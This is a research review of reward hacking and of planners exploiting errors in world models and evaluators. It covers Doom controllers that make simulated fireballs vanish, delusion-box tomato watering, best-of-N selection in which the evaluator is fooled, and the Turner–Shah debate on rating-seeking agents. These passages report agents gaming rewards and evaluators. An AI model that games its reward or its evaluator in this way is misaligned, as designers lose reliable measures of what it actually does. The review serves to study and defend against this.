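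There were three main comparison agents. The base learner used the same algorithm without the filter. In the gridworlds this was DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and on the robots it was TD3, a related method for continuous movements. The Oracle was a base learner that trained on the true reward, which MCVL never sees. The Frozen agent stopped learning after its initial training. All of them started with the same network weights and data, and Opryshko and colleagues ran each with 10 random seeds.

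The base learners pursued the false rewards, and their true performance suffered. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in the end on all seven tasks. In Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, it reached that level faster, perhaps because the filter prevented large changes in behaviour early in training. On HalfCheetah its average was slightly below the Oracle's, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The Frozen agent did much worse than MCVL on the robots, so the filter wasn't succeeding there just by preventing the agent from learning.

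In Reacher, TD3 discovered the bonus whenever the target happened to lie inside the special region. So an agent can come across a false reward while doing exactly what the designer wants. MCVL filtered out these experiences.

### How much the filter adds

A simpler agent in the appendix, which has no filter, makes these results less clear-cut. Its reward model stops learning after the initial training, and the agent then learns from that model's predictions instead of the rewards it receives. This is close to the basic idea of a current evaluator, since the agent keeps judging everything by the reward function it learned first.

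This agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, all except Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. In Absent Supervisor, nine of its ten runs ended below the Oracle's worst run, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. The frozen reward model had trained only on boards with a supervisor, which may explain why it failed on boards without one. MCVL's reward model keeps learning from the experiences that the filter accepts. Opryshko and colleagues don't consider the comparison in Tomato Watering fair, because a special world model helped MCVL there.

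Only one of the seven tasks clearly shows that the filter achieves more than a fixed reward model would. On Ant, the agent with the frozen model matched the Oracle on average, but in one run it exploited errors in that model. The predicted return rose far above anything achievable, while the agent's true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues also varied parts of the method in Box Moving:

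| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Check every experience | Performs about the same but costs more |
| Discard every surprising reward without a check | Doesn't reach the best policy |
| Compare the agent before and after one training step | Doesn't reliably prevent hacking |
| Replace a rejected reward with a large penalty | Works less well than discarding the experience |
| No initial training on safe data | Same as the base learner |
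| 300 steps of initial training | All runs avoid hacking |

One training step is too short because a single experience barely changes the policy. By the time the agent's behaviour changes, its value function and reward model have already learned to rate the false reward highly. The two copies therefore have to train long enough to show how the experience affects behaviour, while the evaluator has not yet learned to rate the false reward highly. Each copy trained for 500 steps in Box Moving, 5,000 in Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, and 7,500 in Rocks and Diamonds.

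Penalties make later checks less reliable because the penalized experiences stay in the buffer and discourage both copies from learning the hack. The copy that was supposed to show what the agent would do then never performs the hack.

Early versions of the method failed in other ways. When the rollouts were too short, a policy that stood still and collected the false reward could outscore one that did the intended task but had to cross several poor states to reach a good state. In Rocks and Diamonds, starting the simulations from the present state didn't work once a rock was in the goal area, because neither copy could get it out. Opryshko and colleagues solved this by starting every simulation from the beginning of the game. That made the comparison informative again, but it doesn't undo damage in the real world.

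They also examined an alternative that penalizes a policy for moving away from a known safe one. For each gridworld, they calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the Oracle's policy above both the safe policy and the hacking policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did so in any run. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in every run with one method of deriving policies from the learned values, but in only 40% or 50% of runs with the other. The best policy can be so far from the safe one that a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevents improvement.

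### What the filter needs

MCVL has to start with data that contains no hacking. If the agent already values the wrong thing, the filter will preserve that value. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect bonus items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. If the reward model had learned early on to value these items, the filter wouldn't reject a policy that did nothing but collect them.

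For the same reason, the filter could block a correction. Suppose the designer of Box Moving decides that the box should go down and changes the reward function. The new rewards would differ from the model's predictions and trigger a check. The copy that learned from them would push the box down, the old estimator would give it a low score, and the filter would discard the experience. The calculation is the same whether a fault or the designer changed the reward, so the designer would have to switch off the filter or retrain the evaluator.

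The filter also became less reliable when the test differed from the starting data. In Absent Supervisor, it missed more of the harmful experiences when the environment showed ten supervisors instead of one, although the change was purely visual. Removing two walls after the initial training had a similar effect.

Each check takes a lot of computation. With the standard gridworld settings, one check requires 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. MCVL limits the slowdown by checking only surprising rewards, but training on the robots still took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as without the filter. HalfCheetah slowed the most, from 65 minutes to 272.

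Tomato Watering shows that the filter also needs a suitable world model. The bucket works like a simple delusion box, making the agent see watered tomatoes everywhere while the real ones dry out. If the simulation predicts what the agent will see, the copy that has learned to use the bucket gets a high score. MCVL avoided the bucket only because Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Outside a toy environment, an agent would have to learn such a model from observations that a delusion box can falsify.

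In all the main experiments, the filter simulated the two copies in the true environment, except for the tomatoes, where it used this corrected version. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned world model only in Box Moving. They trained it on 50 episodes of random play, and the filter worked as well as before. The model could be inexact as long as policies that hack still scored below policies that don't.

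## Plans that exploit errors in the world model

MCVL's filter compares two policies at a time, while a planner compares hundreds or thousands and acts on the one with the best score. Even with an evaluator that scores every future correctly, the planner will choose badly if the best-scoring future is one that won't happen.

Suppose a delivery robot's world model wrongly predicts that an open gate is locked and that a solid hedge has a gap in it. The mistake about the gate makes the robot miss a shortcut, but it still arrives by road. The mistake about the hedge makes the robot drive into it, because the route through the imaginary gap is the shortest one it simulates. A model may underrate plans as often as it overrates them, but a planner will tend to choose the overrated ones.

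Search can also steer towards such mistakes, a problem researchers call model exploitation. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that the optimizer tends to move towards errors in regions where the model had no training data. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy optimized inside a learned model finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

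### Fireballs that never come

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported an early case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs. The agent earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. They first trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

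In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

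Their remedy was to make the simulation less predictable. The model predicts a range of possible next moments, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the simulation picks among them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
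| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers that did best in simulation did slightly worse in the game than a random policy, which survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it did badly because it had no reason to learn to dodge, not because it had found an exploit. Higher temperatures helped up to a point, after which the simulation became too hard to learn from. The scores also varied a lot between games, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best temperature.

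### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by how models rank policies. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the real transition model, and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the learned one. The two models are exploitable if the set of available policies contains a pair, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

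A model that underestimated every return by half would be inaccurate but not exploitable, because it would still rank the policies correctly. A model with very small errors can be exploitable. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions. A left turn earns 3 points at the first and 2 at the second, and a right turn earns nothing. The robot's model is correct except that it gives the second left turn only a 95% chance of paying off, so it values that turn at 1.9. Here are two policies that turn left with different probabilities:

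| Policy | Left at first junction | Left at second junction | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| B | 63% | 30% | 2.49 | 2.46 |

A world model can rank policy B above policy A even though A is better. The paper's main theorem shows that such errors are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, any two transition models rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless they rank all the policies identically or one model gives every policy the same value.

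The proof treats each model's values as a function of the policy. At the junctions, the true value rises by 3 points for each unit of probability in one direction and 2 in the other, while the predicted value rises by 3 and 1.9. Because these gradients point in slightly different directions, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. If the gradients instead point the same way throughout the open subset, the two models rank all policies the same way. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement on a small region forces the same ranking everywhere.

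The theorem still holds when the agent is limited to good policies, meaning all those within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin. It also holds for policies that choose nearly the same action every time.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose the worse policy. In the junction example, always turning left is the best policy under both models, so a planner that found it would make no mistake. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a planner that compares a few hundred fixed action sequences, because a finite list has no open subset.

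### The same result for reward functions

The definition copies an earlier one for rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point per clean room. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, though those are worth more together. If it is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible as long as each policy either always or never cleans a given room.

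This changes if the robot can also choose the probability of cleaning each room. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleaning the kitchen earns it 0.6 points. Cleaning the attic half the time and always cleaning the kitchen earns it 0.5, although this policy is really worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a reversal always exists on policy sets with an open subset, with the same two exceptions as for transition models. The 2026 theorem includes theirs as a special case, since its proof requires only two functions that assign values to policies and works the same way whether they differ in their rewards or their transitions.

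The older proof doesn't extend to world models. A policy's value is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so changing a reward changes the value in proportion. But changing a transition probability also changes which states the agent reaches afterwards, so its effect on the value isn't proportional.

Rewards and models also differ when the set of policies is finite. For rewards, designers can nearly always find a proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward but never reverses its ranking, like the points for the attic and bedroom. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee exists for world models. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward in every state, one earns part of it, and one earns nothing. Every possible world model ranks the three in that order, so no alternative model differs meaningfully from the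 true one, but none can be exploited either.

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but the reverse isn't true. If an agent earns a point for pressing a red button, regardless of where the agent is, then errors in predicting where it goes next can't change the value of always pressing red. But if the designer meant to reward the red button and rewarded the blue one by mistake, the agent would still behave wrongly.

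Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hacking "arguably too strict". It includes policies that score badly on the proxy but do well in reality, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although training would hardly ever find one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people worry about, in which hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that is worse in reality than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

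### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The reversal at the junctions is only 0.01 points, which hardly matters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a graded version. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and each model puts the gap between them at more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

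H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

- ε is the largest gap the designer is willing to ignore.
- δ is the model's worst error about the next step. It is the most by which the predicted probability of any outcome can be wrong, in any state and after any action.
- The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is roughly the number of steps that matter, so γ = 0.99 gives 100.

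If ε is 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so an error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model with an error a hundred times smaller.

The formula comes from a known bound on how much an error of δ can change any policy's value. If one model values policy A above policy B by more than ε, and another values B above A by more than ε, then the two models' values for at least one of these policies differ by more than ε. The safe horizon is where the bound reaches ε.

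The bound is exact. In one example, an agent receives 1 point for each step it spends in a room, and at each step it must press one of two buttons. One button is harmless, and the other has a 1% chance of dropping the agent into a pit where it receives nothing forever. The agent's world model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 points and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the mistake loses exactly 1 point. With an effective horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50, so the mistake loses about 50 points.

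This guarantee would be hard to use with a learned model, because δ is the worst error anywhere. A model that is nearly perfect on familiar states but completely wrong about one unfamiliar state has δ = 1, which limits the safe horizon to 2 steps for ε = 1. The measure also ignores how close a wrong prediction is. If the states distinguish positions one millimetre apart, a model that assigns probability 1 to a gripper position one millimetre from the true one counts as completely wrong. The formula is more useful for showing how errors and horizons trade off than for choosing a horizon for a particular robot.

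### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian and colleagues measured how often search returns a plan that exploits errors in the world model, using models released by other researchers. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. The term comes from image recognition, where a similar search can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% confidence.

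Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round of the search in a simulator, not just the final plan, starting each time from the same position. This shows whether the search had found a working plan and then replaced it. The main experiment uses the DINO-WM world model on Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with the usual 300 samples and 30 rounds.

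Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the plans' scores continued to improve even after their success rate began to drop. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success to 0.28. Tripling the number of candidates instead gave 0.45, which wasn't a significant improvement.

At some round or other, the search had found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Tian and colleagues call this proportion, 52%, the adversarial rate. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. These seven had the highest rates:

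| World model and task | Search method | Problems solved at some round | Failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 14% |

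The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost nothing. Longer search is therefore not always harmful, and the same world model can be easier to exploit on some tasks than on others.

At round 10 of the search on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on model error. A model can therefore look reliable when researchers test it on all candidates. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly points out that a rank correlation summarizes the whole set, while the cross-entropy method acts only on the candidates with the lowest cost.

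Tian and colleagues also tried to detect the adversarial plans without running them. They measured each detector by the probability that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46. No detector exceeded 0.63. This makes sense because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted endings look like the goal, so those endings look realistic even when the actions don't lead to them.

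The failures on Wall came from a mismatch in the training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and adversarial plans exploited the mismatch with actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The most dramatic result is therefore partly due to a data error, and a model trained without it might do much better. The standard check of measuring the model's error on held-out data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that error looked normal.

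### Replanning and shorter rollouts

An agent can recover from a bad plan by replanning if it hasn't done anything irreversible. With a second plan, DINO-WM's success on Wall rose to 0.88. Part of that gain came from shorter searches, because the benchmark's standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. On TwoRoom, a similar task for LeWM, replanning raised success from 0.77 to 0.85. Most benchmarks report only results with replanning, which can hide how often a single search fails.

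Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on simulated experience, starting each rollout from a state the agent had visited in the real environment. A short rollout can then cover any part of a long task without the model simulating the steps before it.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from starting with one-step rollouts and gradually lengthening them to 15 steps. Keeping them at one step throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length. With 500-step rollouts, the policy could not learn effectively. The trained policy's predicted returns closely followed its real ones, which suggests that it wasn't exploiting errors in the model.

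Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between predicted and real returns that grows with the square of the effective horizon. The bound was tightest for rollouts of zero steps, so initially their theory gave no reason to use the model at all. It justified rollouts only after they measured how well their models predicted the results of new policies and found that they did so better than the theory had assumed.

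*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between predicted and actual returns for a planner that swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that the gap is probably small because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step. The drawback is that the planner depends more on the value function.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Several world models trained on the same task usually agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses this disagreement in a planner called PETS, which has five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. For every candidate action sequence, the planner simulates 20 futures, divides them among the networks, and averages the rewards. A plan that exploits one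 network's mistake gets a high reward in only some of those futures.

If the mistake is large enough, it can still win on average. Other methods therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which can be based on how much the networks disagree. Here is how three routes would score with five networks, if the penalty is the standard deviation of their predictions:

| Route | Predictions | Average | Score after penalty | True value |
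|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known road | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap that one network predicts | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Gap that all five predict | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty for disagreement only removes mistakes that the networks don't share, and networks trained on the same faulty records are likely to share theirs. Tian and colleagues retrained the extra networks without correcting the position labels, which may be why the penalty raised success on Wall only to 0.61 in their comparison.

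*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods of this kind for agents that learn from limited data. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the model's rewards. MOReL turns very uncertain transitions into dead ends in the simulation, which discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions.

Chua and colleagues found that ensembles of networks that each predict a range of outcomes worked best on three of four tasks, and single networks that predict one outcome worked worst. A single network that predicted a range did better than an ensemble whose members each predicted one outcome, so representing randomness in the world seems to have mattered at least as much as having several models. These experiments measured how well the agents learned the tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about plans exploiting model errors.

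Methods that keep the agent where its model is reliable also give up any improvement that lies beyond the data, as *SAFER* points out. If the hedge really had a gap that no robot had driven through, a cautious planner would keep taking the road. *SAFER* instead has an expert annotate staged examples of the failures a planner would run into, and refits the model on the states the planner reaches. *RENEW* proposes using preferences to repair exploited models.

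### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' own remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted results. They trained a small network on real recordings to look at two successive states and infer the actions between them. The planner applies this network to the states that the world model predicts and compares the answer with the actions in the plan. On Wall, an adversarial plan might contain very large actions while its predicted states show only a moderate movement. The mismatch counts against it:

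adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

In each round, the planner sets the weight λ based on its candidates, so that the penalty has a similar influence whatever the scale of the costs.

These world models predict one state per block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. For example, moving left and then right can end in the same place as moving right and then left. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it inferred this sum almost perfectly, but a version that inferred the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

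These are the results on Wall for the cross-entropy method with a single plan:

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Stop the search early | 0.56 |
| Penalize disagreement in an ensemble | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| Retrain on corrected data, without the check | 0.82 |

The check also raised success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.79, and it added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The largest gain was on Wall, where success for MPPI with JEPA-WM rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The check helped less when the agent could replan. In that setting, success rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube and from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall.

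It improved all seven of the planners that often lost working plans, though two of the gains were not statistically significant. It did not significantly improve any of the six planners that rarely lost one, and success fell for five of them, at worst from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems. This requires carrying out many plans that may fail, which is easy in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous with a real robot.

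Whether the check works also depends on the kind of error. If a world model predicted that the agent could walk through a wall at normal speed, the actions would match the predicted movement, and the plan could pass.

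## Plans that exploit errors in the evaluator

A planner with a perfect world model can still choose a bad plan if its evaluator overrates that plan. This can happen without anyone tampering with the evaluator. Almost any imperfect reward function ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but how much a planner loses depends on how many plans it compares and on the kind of errors the evaluator makes.

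### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 such plans scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value averages only about 2.3. The evaluator's errors average zero over all the plans, but the winner's error tends to be positive because plans with large positive errors are more likely to score highest. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

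The share of a high score that reflects true value depends on the two spreads:

expected true value = score × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

- σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values.
- σ_E is the standard deviation of the errors.

If the plans' true values and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the top plan's score reflects its true value. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth does, so the top plan out of 1,000 scores about 10.2 and is worth about 1.0. The plan chosen with the less accurate evaluator scores much higher but is worth less than half as much.

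Here is the average true value of the highest-scoring plan for searches of different sizes:

| Plans compared | No error | Error spread of 1 | Error spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

In this example, more search always leads to a better plan, even with a poor evaluator. The evaluator's score does overstate the chosen plan's value by a growing amount. Extra search can make the result worse only if the errors are of a different kind.

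### Heavy tails and rare bugs

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone accepts only plans that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve, as with financial returns. The paper proves that if the evaluator's errors are independent of the plans' true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted plans approaches the average of all plans. If the errors have light tails, like a bell curve, and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

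An extremely high score usually comes from a good plan with a fairly large error if the plans' true values and the evaluator's errors both follow bell curves, but from an ordinary plan with an enormous error if the errors are heavy-tailed.

A rare bug can have a similar effect in a finite search. Suppose the evaluator with an error spread of 1 also has a bug that adds 100 points to one plan in 10,000, whatever the plan is worth. The best-scoring of 10 plans is still worth about 1.1, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is worth about 2.1, slightly less than without the bug. But the best-scoring of 10,000 is worth only about 1.1, because a search of that size has a 63% chance of including a plan with the bug.

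To test whether real evaluators have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The scores of ordinary generated answers looked close to a bell curve, but some results for random text were ambiguous. These findings are only mildly reassuring because the positive result for light tails also requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad plans but makes errors with a spread of 2 about mediocre ones. The highest scores go to mediocre plans, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value.

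### Best-of-N selection in language models

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. This separates the evaluator's errors from prediction errors, because the reward model scores finished answers, not predicted ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested the method on school maths problems, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. As N increased, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

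*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes such reversals to competition between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are right, and that right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to about 59%. But above a score of 4, there are about 17 wrong answers for every right one, so when N is very large, the chosen answer is almost always wrong.

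More elaborate searches run into the same problem. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), extra rollouts can lower accuracy when the rewards that guide a tree search are imperfect. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on feedback from models that grade each step of an argument earned nearly perfect grades while their accuracy stagnated.

### Robots that plan with learned rewards

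Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. They used the exact simulator as the world model, so any error in the planner's scores came from the reward model, which they trained on people's or a program's judgments of which of two clips was better. The planner used MPPI with 256 variations of 20 steps each, drawn around the actions of a cloned policy that imitates recorded behaviour. "Gentle" search spreads its weight over many variations, and "hard" search puts nearly all of it on the best-scoring ones. These are the true returns:

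| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

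Hard search lowered the return in every row of the table. On the drawer task with human labels, its return was 76% lower than the cloned policy's, and it failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it every time. On Hopper, hard search did badly even with the true reward, because a 20-step rollout ends before the robot falls over, so errors in the reward model don't account for all of that loss.

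One of the researchers labeled the drawer clips by comparing them in pairs, without knowing their true returns. They couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs, but agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the undecided pairs, it never opened the drawer. A planner compares plans that are all fairly similar, so it needs an evaluator that can rank close cases.

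The usual accuracy check therefore did not reveal the problem. The reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, yet its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The Hopper model, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. An evaluator has to be tested on the kinds of plans the search will produce.

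Search can help even when the evaluator is imperfect. On a task where the arm opens a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search also became safe on the drawer task, but not on the plate task.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect in a robot that picks one of up to 75 candidate movements. The study added errors to the simulator that scores the candidates, so it also concerns the world model. Over 60 tasks, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of attempts with no selection, 47.0% with 75 candidates and a faulty simulator, and 49.8% with 75 candidates and an accurate one. More choice still helped on average. But under one kind of error, a rule that rejects any movement with a predicted safety violation would have picked an unsafe movement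 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75, and no filter based on the same predictions can catch these cases.

### Ratings and outcomes

Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to find the plan with the highest rating. The problem arises even if the agent never tampers with the evaluator, which can be a mathematical function that exists only inside the planning software. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and some of them will get a huge rating by mistake. Suppose the rating comes from simulated people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some plan would contain something that impairs their judgment and makes them return an enormous number. An agent that searches every possible plan would prefer that one to any plan that makes diamonds.

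Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the outcome itself. In one example, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or about actually working hard and behaving well. The two versions of the boy act alike at first. As the one who cares about ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better ratings. A superintelligent version of him might find a meaningless scribble that makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million. The boy who cares about the work itself would not choose the scribble, because he can predict that it wouldn't lead to any work.

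Turner objects to designs in which a high rating is the main or only thing the agent seeks, and to treating a search over all possible plans as the ideal. These objections don't apply to all planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day and picks the one that sounds most fun is rating plans, but their goal is to have fun.

In the comments, Byrnes replied that the objection applies to simple, fixed evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. He added that an evaluator could also take into account whether a plan seems suspicious. He also thought the comparison between the two designs was uneven. If a programmer tries to make an AI value diamonds, the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. The AI would then see its plan as a clever way to make diamonds, while the programmer would see it as exploiting an error.

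Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same point, arguing that instilling values in an agent can fail as easily as building an evaluator can. The mother's son might come to value difficult work for its own sake, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. A designer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards an agent for them may produce an agent that wants pictures. Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, since something had to generate those plans. He added that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the particular agent using it can't exploit it.

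Charles Foster defended Turner's position by arguing that it requires fewer things to go right. Designers who want an agent to produce diamonds only have to teach it to value diamonds, whereas if they teach it to seek high ratings, they also have to build an evaluator that it can't fool. Shah answered that instilling the right values and building such an evaluator are both hard because it is hard to judge an AI's plans accurately. Designers who can't do that will reward the wrong plans in training and so instil the wrong values. By the end of the exchange, Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, but still preferred the agent that values diamonds.

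Turner is right that a wider search selects more strongly for the evaluator's mistakes, and that an agent can exploit those mistakes without changing the evaluator. The robot experiments show this with only 256 candidates. However, in some of their cases searching against a flawed evaluator helped, so it doesn't follow that every such design must fail. The effect of a superintelligent search is still a matter of argument.

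Shah's and Byrnes's main reply is also sound. Telling an agent to care about outcomes doesn't remove the evaluator, because a planner has to recognize a good outcome in its simulations. If it learned to recognize hard work from examples, it will have learned some errors too, and a wide enough search could find them. The boy who cares about work is safer mainly because he thinks of only a few plans and, if he discovered that he had fooled himself, would see that as a reason to change course. A designer could try to build both features into a planner.

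### Searching less

The simplest response is to stop the search before it does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how selection works, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point, but finding it requires some measurement of the true reward. The stopping rule in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses only the scores and is designed for cases where they separate right answers from wrong ones.

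A planner can also choose at random among its high-scoring plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 and called it quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, and draws a plan at random from, say, the top 1% by score. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. In the example with the bug, one plan in 10,000 has the extra 100 points, so the quantilizer picks such a plan 1% of the time, however many plans it considers. Its choice is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 1.1 for the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans.

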